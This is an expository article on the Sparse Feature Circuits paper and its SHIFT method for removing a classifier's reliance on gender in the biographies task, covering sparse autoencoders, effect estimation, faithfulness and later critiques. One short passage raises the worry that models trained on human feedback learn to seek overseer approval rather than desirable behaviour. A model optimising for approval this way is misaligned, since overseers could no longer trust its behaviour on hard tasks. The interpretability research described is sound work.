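# Sparse feature circuits and the SHIFT method for removing spurious cues

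## The problem of spurious cues and the tools the method uses

Sparse feature circuits explain how a language model (a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text) produces a given behaviour, in terms of internal parts that a person can understand. SHIFT applies the same idea to remove a classifier's reliance on a signal that its makers did not want it to use. Both come from one paper by Samuel Marks, David Bau and Aaron Mueller of Northeastern University, independent researcher Can Rager, Eric Michaud of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion.

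*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR, claims that its circuits explain model behaviour with fewer and more readable parts than earlier circuits, whose parts were neurons or other coarse components. It also claims that a person can correct a classifier by inspecting such a circuit and deleting the irrelevant parts, even when the training data give no hint that anything is wrong with the classifier. Marks and colleagues also automated the search and produced circuits for thousands of behaviours that nobody had picked out in advance. They posted the first version on 28 March 2024, with experiments on one very small model, Pythia-70M. The conference version, which they presented as a talk in April 2025, adds Google's larger Gemma-2-2B.

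### Spurious cues and disambiguating data

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. If two signals in the examples both predict the label, the classifier may learn to use either one or a mixture, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy on those examples. In the paper's test case, the classifier should tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. Gender is then a spurious cue, a signal that predicts the training labels but is not what the classifier is meant to use.

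The paper cites a real example from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and one where 1.2% did. Ranking X-rays only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each system, and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana. Much of the pooled score seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart, which a network could do for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. When the researchers resampled the data to give the two systems very different pneumonia rates, the pooled score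 rose, but the score in Indiana did not improve.

A classifier may not use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines an attribute a as spuriously correlated with a label y when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data, and separately examines which of these attributes the trained model relies on. The intended signal would also satisfy this inequality. Whether a cue is spurious depends on what people wanted the classifier to learn, which cannot be determined from training set statistics.

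Most remedies get around this with disambiguating data, meaning labelled examples in which the cue and the intended signal disagree, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods for image classifiers. One of them, Group DRO, divides the examples into groups by class and cue, and trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Another, Deep Feature Reweighting, refits the classifier's last layer on a small set in which the groups are balanced. Four of the five methods require group labels for at least some of the examples. Delzer and Bender found that this made the methods harder to use in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible and the automatic tool they tried worked poorly when the rare groups were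 very small. The fifth method, which adds counterfactual images to the training set, does not require group labels and improved generalisation most consistently.

The biographies are harder still, since two of the four groups do not occur in training at all. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this case perfect spurious correlation. Reweighting the groups cannot help, because the missing groups have no examples to weight. The method needs extra information from outside the labelled data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), which also allows for missing groups, uses a broader label that covers the classes. SHIFT uses a person's judgement about the model's internals.

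Marks and colleagues want a method that needs no disambiguating labels, partly because the way the data arise sometimes rules such labels out, as when each class comes from a different source. They also raise a more speculative worry about language models that learn from human feedback, whose reward depends on what an overseer approves of. On tasks that the overseer can judge well, "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" predict the reward equally well, so the reward does not favour learning the second over the first. The two differ on harder tasks, for which nobody has reliable labels. Marks and colleagues also object in principle to a model's use of unintended signals, however well those signals predict.

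### Classifiers that behave identically

Three weeks after the first version of the paper, Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, stated the worry as a general problem. Two classifiers C1 and C2 are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if C1(x) = C2(x) for every x in the set. Only one of them reaches its answers in the intended way, and the task is to identify that one without any labelled example on which they disagree. Because their outputs on the ambiguous set are identical, the evidence has to come from what happens inside the classifiers. Marks calls this approach cognition-based oversight.

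In the relaxed form of the problem, the investigator may see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct labels. In the hard form, the investigator may not see those inputs either, but may use general text, such as the text used to train the underlying language model. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard form.

A reader of the post disputed that description, arguing that people interpret the model's components by looking at examples from a large general corpus, which surely contains female professors and male nurses, so the method may be closer to the relaxed form. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have served about as well, because they are enough to recognise a component that responds to female pronouns. They could not rule out that the component responds to female pronouns only when these refer to a nurse, but he thought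 that an odd hypothesis to take seriously. He conceded that such hypotheses might be harder to rule out for larger models and subtler behaviours. His reply is plausible for gender, but he offered no experiment to support it.

Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another labels them by whether smart people believe them. In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, he expects the inspection step to "completely fail" here, because a person would have to tell an internal signal for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". He is more hopeful about a classifier that should report whether a diamond is still in a vault but instead reports whether the camera shows one, because its dependence on the camera ought to be visible inside the classifier.

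Methods that look inside a model also have less to offer when bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, because ordinary training will usually beat them. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers the slogan "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." That leaves the cases where bad behaviour is hard to elicit or detect. Samuel Marks now leads a team at Anthropic that works on these cases, and his MATS profile points to the 2024 post for a sense of the team's direction.

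### From neurons to features

To judge what a classifier uses, a person must be able to interpret its parts one at a time. As a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its components produces an activation, a list of numbers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, MLP layers process each token separately, and the residual stream is the running sum of the outputs so far. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of an activation.

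Neurons are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues said in their conference talk that neurons do many unrelated things at once, a property known as polysemanticity. One neuron with a large effect on the biographies classifier responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence that contains capitals or numbers. They could not work out whether the classifier used it to detect gender or profession. They also asked people to rate how interpretable components of Pythia-70M were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, and the neurons that mattered most for the biographies classifier averaged 36.0. For the learned directions described below, the corresponding averages were 52.8 and 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from a random sample of people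 would probably have varied more.

The alternative is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation x it gives

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. The non-negative number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present on the token. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of the activation that the other terms fail to reconstruct. Training penalises the size of the error and, for the Pythia SAEs, the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most feature activations to zero. The Pythia SAEs have 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. For Gemma, the authors used the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,384 features each.

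A toy example with two coordinates shows what this buys. Suppose that the SAE has learned several features, among them v₁ = (1, 0), which is active on female names, and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which is active on nursing words. On some token the activation is x = (3.4, 2.3), the offset is b = (0.5, 0), and only these two features are active, with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 3. Then

(3.4, 2.3) = 1 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0) + (0.1, −0.1)

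and the last term is the error. The first neuron has the value 3.4, of which 1 comes from the female names and 1.8 from the nursing words. Setting that neuron to zero would damage both signals. Setting f₁ to zero changes x to (2.4, 2.3) and leaves the nursing signal as it was.

The method keeps the error term, which makes the two sides of the equation exactly equal. The researchers can therefore replace x with the sum without changing the model's output. Without the error term, they would be explaining a slightly different model. The errors are small but not negligible, since the Pythia SAEs explain 83% to 99% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and component type. However, a circuit can then contain error nodes that nobody can interpret.

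Later work undercuts the claim that neuron circuits must be large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons took neurons from the output of an MLP layer, after the layer has mixed its values together. They instead took neurons from one step earlier, where the layer applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, this made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way of scoring importance, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, which put neurons on a par with SAE features. A small circuit is not necessarily easy to interpret, though in a second task the researchers found small groups of neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state. These results do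 not affect the ratings above, which concern how well people understand single units.

### Ablation and the indirect effect

Examining the inputs that activate a feature shows what it responds to, but not whether the model's answer causally depends on it. The simplest way to test this is ablation, which means setting the feature's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and seeing how the model's output changes.

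A finer test swaps in the value from a different input. The paper's example uses "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input. The output measure is

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

which is higher the more the model prefers the plural verb. First run the model on "The teachers" and record the activation a_patch of some component a. Then run it on "The teacher", force that one component to take the value a_patch, and let the rest of the model run on. The indirect effect is the resulting change in m:

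IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

If m is −3 for "The teacher" and −1 after the swap (invented numbers), the indirect effect is 2, and the component substantially affects the choice of verb. The effect is called indirect because the change of input reaches the output only through this component. For tasks without natural pairs, such as the biographies, the paper sets a_patch to zero, so the indirect effect measures the effect of ablating the component.

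Measuring the effect of every component directly takes too much compute. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with three SAEs each, about 1.3 million features in total, and each feature would need its own run of the model for every input. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient of m with respect to a measures how fast m changes for small changes in a.

Attribution patching, the cheaper estimate, multiplies the gradient at the clean value by the full change in activation:

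IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all components at once. The estimate assumes that m has a constant slope from a_clean to a_patch. Integrated gradients avoids this assumption by averaging the gradients at 10 equally spaced points between the two values, then multiplying the average by the same change.

For example, suppose m(a) = max(0, a − 3), so the component has no influence until its activation passes 3, and a goes from 2 to 5. The true effect is m(5) − m(2) = 2. The gradient at a = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 × 3 = 0 and misses the component. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points, from 5 down to 2.3 in steps of 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 3 and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The error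 of 0.1 comes from using only ten points.

Neural networks contain many such thresholds, so this failure matters in practice. *Sparse Feature Circuits* compares both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was significantly more accurate there, and the paper uses it in its experiments. It takes more computation because components that feed into one another need separate calculations, and the extra computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the network.

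Arora and colleagues argue that integrated gradients is slow, and noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when it computes the gradient. It needs one backward pass, while their implementation of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP gave better circuits in almost all their comparisons, but for SAE features the gain was slight on MLP outputs and absent on the residual stream.

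## How a feature circuit is found and how well it explains the model

An effect estimate can show that a feature matters to a behaviour, but not which other features it works through. Marks and colleagues therefore build a graph whose nodes are features and SAE errors, and whose links show which later nodes each node directly affects. The procedure needs a language model, SAEs for the model's components, a dataset and an output measure m.

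### Building the graph

The first step is to replace the activation at every component that has an SAE with the SAE's sum of features, offset and error. The feature activations and errors are then part of the model's computation, so standard software can compute the gradient of m with respect to each of them. Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. Otherwise, because the error equals the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, a small increase in a feature would raise the reconstruction and lower the error by the same amount, and every feature's gradient would be zero. Each error is a vector but counts as a single node.

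The second step estimates every node's indirect effect on every example, averages over the examples, and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Because the sign is ignored, the circuit can also include nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer.

With paired inputs, the estimate multiplies a gradient by the change in activation, so a feature that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, even if the model needs it. A circuit found from "The teacher" and "The teachers" therefore explains why the model's answer differs between the two, but it does not explain everything the model needs to produce a verb. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which builds feature circuits in the same way from the residual stream alone, reports that about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example get a nonzero score.

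The third step scores the links. Take an earlier node u and a later node d. The weight of the link is the change in m when d takes the value it would have if u had its patch value and all nodes between u and d kept their clean values. Holding the intermediate nodes fixed isolates the direct influence of u on d. In gradient form,

weight(u → d) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u, intermediate nodes fixed) × (u_patch − u_clean)

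Suppose, with invented numbers, that the swap raises u by 2, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 3 for each unit of d. The link from u to d then has weight 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. A second threshold removes the weak links.

The method averages a feature's effects differently depending on whether the texts share a template. Sentences built from a template have the subject in the same position every time, so the method treats one feature at two positions as two nodes and averages each node's effect over the examples. Biographies follow no template, so the method sums a feature's effects over all tokens in each text and then averages over texts, and each feature appears in the circuit once.

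### Faithfulness and completeness

The node scores measure what happens when one node changes and the rest of the model runs on. Effects of this kind need not add up. If two features back each other up, ablating either one may do nothing, while ablating both destroys the behaviour. The circuit as a whole therefore needs its own test. Marks and colleagues use

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

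Here m(M) is the average of m for the full model, and m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit C takes its mean value over the dataset. m(∅) is the average when all nodes take their mean values, which leaves the model with information about the task but none about the particular sentence. Completeness is the same formula applied to the model without the circuit.

For example, let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, with m(M) = 4.0 and m(∅) = 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. Ideally, faithfulness would be 1 and completeness 0.

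Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out nodes that work against the correct answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the formula but pointed out that researchers use it for two purposes. Some look for the parts of the model that help performance, so a higher score is better. Others want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so the best score is exactly 1. Sparse feature circuits serve the second purpose.

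### Subject-verb agreement

The main test uses four sentence types in which the verb must match the subject in number. The simplest is "The parents", followed by "are" or "is". In the types that look hardest, another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". The test pairs sentences that differ only in the number of the subject.

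On held-out pairs, about 100 nodes in the feature circuit explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance and about 50,000 to explain half of Gemma's. In the completeness tests, ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with every SAE error left in place. Eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

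These counts make the features look somewhat better than they should, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did moderate harm. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the performance that any circuit could reach, presumably because all information passes between layers through the residual stream. *RelP* (2025), which named the RelP effect estimate, repeated the agreement test and found the same pattern. So the features are necessary for the behaviour, but they are not sufficient without the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

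The evaluation also skips the first third of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contain different words from those used in the search. This is reasonable, but the scores apply only to the later two thirds. They also do not test the links, because the evaluation ablates nodes, and the nodes that remain can still influence one another along paths that the graph does not show.

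Human ratings of the readability of Pythia-70M's features varied with the task. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, above the 52.8 of random features but well below the 81.5 of the features that mattered most for the biographies task. The raters, all from one Slack channel, saw the texts on which a unit was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. Many labelled features by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"), which may have lowered the scores of the agreement features.

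### A circuit for relative clauses

Such a graph can show how a model chooses the verb after "The girl that the teacher sees", which should be "has" because the subject is "girl". Marks and colleagues labelled the nodes of one circuit for each model by hand, and describe two pathways. In the first, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others then promote matching verb forms. The second begins the same way, but features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the clause's last word, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase. One of these is active throughout a plural noun phrase but switches off on a singular phrase inside it.

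Both models seem to reuse this mechanism across different grammatical constructions. In each, the circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. This is some evidence that the labels describe something general.

However, the labelled circuits explain little of the behaviour. To keep the hand-labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues set the threshold so that faithfulness was just above 0.2. The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21. In the example above, a faithfulness of 0.21 would raise the preference for the correct verb from 0.5 to about 1.2, compared with 4.0 for the full model. Marks and colleagues do not explain why 86 nodes explain so little here when about 100 explain most of Pythia's performance overall. Some of the 86 are error nodes,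 which they could label only by their position or by the features around them. They also report no experiment that disables one pathway and leaves the other intact. "Interpretable causal graph" is a fair name for the method's output, but nobody has labelled a graph large enough to explain most of the behaviour.

### Circuits for behaviours nobody chose

Linguists already knew to look for agreement. To find other behaviours, Marks and colleagues collected tokens from a large text corpus that Pythia-70M predicted confidently and correctly. They then grouped the tokens by the model's internal activations, estimated effects or gradients, and computed a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the tasks.

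Some groups of texts are informative. In one, the next token continues a sequence, such as "Step 4" after three earlier steps. The circuit for this apparently single skill combines general features for "the next number or letter" with narrow ones that respond to one repeated pattern, such as a "3" that followed the same word earlier. In another group, the next word is "to", and the circuit again has two mechanisms. One handles words that can take an infinitive directly ("asked to"), and the other handles objects that come before an infinitive ("direct the user to").

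Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate these groups and circuits is an open problem. They picked the examples by inspection, and the thousands of circuits on their website have no labels. The experiment shows that the search runs without supervision, but it is still unknown how many of the circuits are accurate or readable.

### Are features better parts than neurons?

Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small as feature circuits when they took neurons from inside the MLP layer and scored them with RelP, so the original comparison did not settle whether feature circuits are smaller. They used the same four sentence types and built on Marks and colleagues' released code. When they used neurons from the MLP output and integrated gradients, as in the original, neuron circuits were again far larger. The advantage of the inner neurons held in Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models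 in the original comparison. Giving that model's SAEs about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 did not make the feature circuits notably smaller.

Their explanation is that the layer's nonlinear function makes individual inner coordinates more likely to be meaningful on their own, whereas a single coordinate of the mixed output has no special status. The large neuron counts in the original comparison are therefore at least partly due to where Marks and colleagues looked for neurons.

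This undermines the claim about size more than the claim about readability. Arora and colleagues compared one kind of component at a time, whereas the original circuits mix attention, MLP and residual stream nodes, so the two papers' node counts are not directly comparable. They also concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. One important neuron in their agreement circuit is negative on plural English subjects and, less cleanly, positive on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Deciding whether to keep or delete that neuron would be harder than deciding about a feature for female names. Neurons do, however, leave no reconstruction error.

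*MIB* shares three authors with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Aaron Mueller, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov). Its finding that SAE features are no better than neurons comes from a track on locating a known variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, which is separate from its tests of circuits. In this track, a method selects some neurons or features of an activation and replaces their values with those from another input. It succeeds if the model's answer changes as it should if those parts carried the variable. For the variable that represents the answer itself in Gemma-2-2B, selected neurons succeeded in 84% of cases and selected SAE features in 73%, averaged over layers. A method that learns new directions for the variable with supervision reached 95%.

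These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, one of the kinds that performed badly in the agreement circuits. The result is therefore evidence against any general claim that SAEs divide activations better. But the benchmark selects units using a variable given in advance, and it does not test whether a person could recognise them. SHIFT needs units that a person can recognise without knowing what to look for.

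In the track on circuits, Mueller and colleagues mostly tested larger components. Estimates based on integrated gradients did best, and the variant from *Sparse Feature Circuits* was competitive but slower. The search procedure therefore did better on the benchmark than the SAE features did. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark improved circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

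More fundamentally, SAE features may not be the units the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. In the more realistic of two settings, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, including JumpReLU, the design used in the Gemma SAEs. Artificial data may be a poor guide to language models, and the ablation results hold whether or not the features are "true" ones. Still, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a circuit's nodes are units the model uses.

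### Later ways of tracing circuits

Newer methods build circuits from different parts, such as the features of transcoders. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so it imitates the layer's computation instead of describing one activation. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents software for transcoder circuits, based on a method from Anthropic. The software freezes the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt, so earlier features act linearly on later ones and it can compute the links exactly instead of estimating them. It needs only that prompt, not a dataset. When Gemma-2-2B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the resulting graph of linked features included some for Texas. Suppressing these and amplifying features for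 California changed the top answer from Austin to Sacramento. But the graphs do not explain why the model attended to particular tokens, and they still contain error nodes. Hanna and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for single prompts into an account of a whole task.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and the links of a circuit are actual weights. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The one that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 links. From a circuit that counts nested brackets, they correctly predicted that very long lists would mislead the model. These lists also misled ordinary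 models of similar ability. Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input is a harder test than faithfulness on more sentences from the same template. Gao and colleagues criticise SAE feature circuits for needing thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links, which presumably refers to explaining nearly all of a behaviour. But their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and their attempts to use them to explain existing models are preliminary.

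## How SHIFT works and what it did on the biographies test

SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It needs a classifier built on a language model, SAEs for the model's components, and the labelled data used to train the classifier. Marks and colleagues describe four steps, and the last is optional.

### The four steps

The first step finds the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its own training data. The output measure is the loss,

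m = −log C(y | x)

where C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for the input x. A feature's indirect effect is then the estimated change in this loss when the feature is ablated. Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and that ablating one feature lowers this to 0.6. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the feature has an effect of about 0.41. If gender and profession both predict the training labels, features for either can have large effects, and the size of an effect does not reveal which kind a feature is.

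In the second step, a person inspects every feature in the circuit. Marks and colleagues used Neuronpedia, a website that displays the texts on which a feature is most active and the words it directly makes more or less likely. One feature, from the attention output of layer 3 in Pythia-70M, is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They judged that it probably represented gender and removed it. Another, from the residual stream of layer 2, is active on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it.

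The third step sets the rejected features to zero whenever the classifier runs. This can hurt the classifier on its intended task, because some rejected features may carry a little information about profession and because the classification head (the linear formula that turns the model's activations into a label) still has weights that suit the old activations.

The fourth step retrains the head, with the ablations in place, on the same biased data as before, in which gender predicts the label perfectly. The head can relearn gender only if information about gender survives the ablation. If little survives, profession is the easier signal to learn. Retraining therefore repairs the damage from the ablations and also tests whether the person removed enough.

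### The biographies

The data come from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They took each person's occupation from the biography's first sentence, inferred gender from the pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

Marks and colleagues used only the professors and nurses. Their training data, which they call the "ambiguous set", contains only male professors and female nurses. Their test data, the "balanced set", contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A classifier that relied entirely on gender would be perfect on the training set but get every male nurse and female professor in the test set wrong.

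The classifier averages one layer's residual stream activations over all tokens in a biography, then applies a linear head. For Pythia-70M, the researchers chose layer 4 because it did best on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. For Gemma-2-2B, many layers did equally well on those biographies, so they used the balanced set to choose the layer. They picked layer 22, where the unedited classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They say they never used the balanced set to tune SHIFT itself. But this choice makes the Gemma baseline unusually bad, so the improvement on Gemma is probably larger than a user would see at a typical layer.

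The Pythia circuit has 67 features, and Marks and colleagues removed 55 of them. Many features in this circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, while a few respond to nursing words or to passages about science and academia. The Gemma circuit has 46 features, and they removed 43. They kept any Gemma features that are active mainly on the start-of-text marker, because these can have large effects but nobody could interpret them.

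### What the researchers compared it with

Concept bottleneck probing is the main alternative to SHIFT because it also needs no disambiguating labels. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. For the intended task, they listed 20 keywords about nursing and academia, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They took the model's internal activation for each keyword and subtracted the average over all 20 to get one direction per keyword. They then measured how closely each biography's averaged activation pointed in each direction, and trained a linear classifier on those 20 numbers alone. Gender can still influence the classifier if, for example, the model's direction for "nurse" partly encodes "female".

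The other comparisons are for calibration:

- Random ablation removes the same number of SAE features, chosen at random.
- The feature skyline uses the balanced set to find the circuit features that contribute most to predicting gender, and ablates as many of them as the person removed.
- The neuron skyline does the same with neurons, setting them to their average values. It stands in for SHIFT with neurons, which the researchers abandoned because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.
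- The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels.

The scores below are percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. "Worst" is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
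|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
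| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

### Reading the results

SHIFT with retraining nearly matches the oracle on both models, although the oracle was trained on labels that SHIFT did not use. The gender score stays close to 50 after retraining, so the head relearned little about gender.

Without retraining, the two models differ. On Gemma, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is only 50.0, far below the 86.7 of concept bottleneck probing. A correct profession prediction always matches gender for male professors and female nurses, the two groups seen in training, but never for male nurses and female professors. Because the four groups are equal in size, the average accuracy on the two unseen groups is 50 plus the profession score minus the gender score. For Gemma after SHIFT, that is 50 + 76.0 − 51.5 = 74.5. The same reasoning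 gives an average of 77.5 for the two seen groups, so the edited classifier treats the two pairs almost alike. A worst-group accuracy of 50 is possible only if one unseen group is at 50 and the other is at about 99. Most likely, the edited classifier had stopped using gender but now predicted one of the two professions too often. Retraining the head can easily correct this imbalance.

This also affects the comparison with concept bottleneck probing, whose linear classifier is trained on the restricted inputs. SHIFT with retraining is the closer match, and its worst-group accuracy is 21.3 points higher on Pythia and 6.2 points higher on Gemma. The skylines have no retraining step, so they should be compared with SHIFT without retraining.

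In that comparison, SHIFT, which relies on human judgement, did about as well as the "feature skyline", which chooses features with the help of gender labels. SHIFT beat the skyline by 13.1 points on Pythia's worst group and lost by 6.7 on Gemma's. It can beat a skyline because ranking features one at a time does not guarantee the best set. Ablating neurons instead of features worked much worse. Removing the neurons most involved in predicting gender made Gemma do even worse on its worst group, which Marks and colleagues explain by noting that these neurons also help to identify the profession.

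It is harder to tell how much the person's judgement contributed on Gemma, where they kept only three features. Random ablation is a weak control because it draws from a very large number of features, most of which are inactive on any given text. A more informative control would ablate the whole circuit, including the three features the person kept, and then retrain the head, but the published comparisons do not include one.

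Later papers used the same biographies but did not have a person choose which features to remove. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the choice, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used the feature skyline to test specialised SAEs. The skyline is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it needs gender labels on balanced data, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

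### A second run, and a larger model

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports SHIFT results for Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. It also lists Pythia results, but nearly all of them match the original paper's exactly and were probably copied from it. On Gemma-2-2B, worst-group accuracy was 43.7% after SHIFT and 92.4% after retraining, close to the original 50.0% and 92.9%. The unedited classifier's worst-group accuracy differed more, at 4.1% compared with the original 18.2%. The result after retraining therefore seems reliable, but the size of the improvement depends on a baseline that varies between runs.

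On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT with retraining reached 90.3% on the worst group, and concept bottleneck probing reached 91.5%. SHIFT's lead over concept bottleneck probing shrank from 21 points on the smallest model to about 6 on the middle one, and disappeared on the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger models represent profession more cleanly, a list of 20 keywords may be enough for this task.

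Yin and colleagues also found that the task does not require a causal circuit. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a sparse linear classifier to the SAE features of a single layer. A person reviews the features with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero, and the researchers then retrain the classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Gemma-2-2B and 91.5% on Gemma-2-9B, slightly above SHIFT on both. On the larger model, the computation took about two minutes, compared with almost 18 for SHIFT, not counting the person's time. CircuitLasso still relies on readable features and human judgement, so its success supports SHIFT's use of them, but not its more elaborate step of tracing effects through the whole model.

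### Would deleting words do as well?

A critic on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, argued in 2025 that the biographies task is too easy to validate SHIFT. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia were in the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer has processed it. The embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so its features can only reflect which token is present. Ablating only those ten, without retraining, gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's benefit on Pythia could therefore be obtained by removing features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

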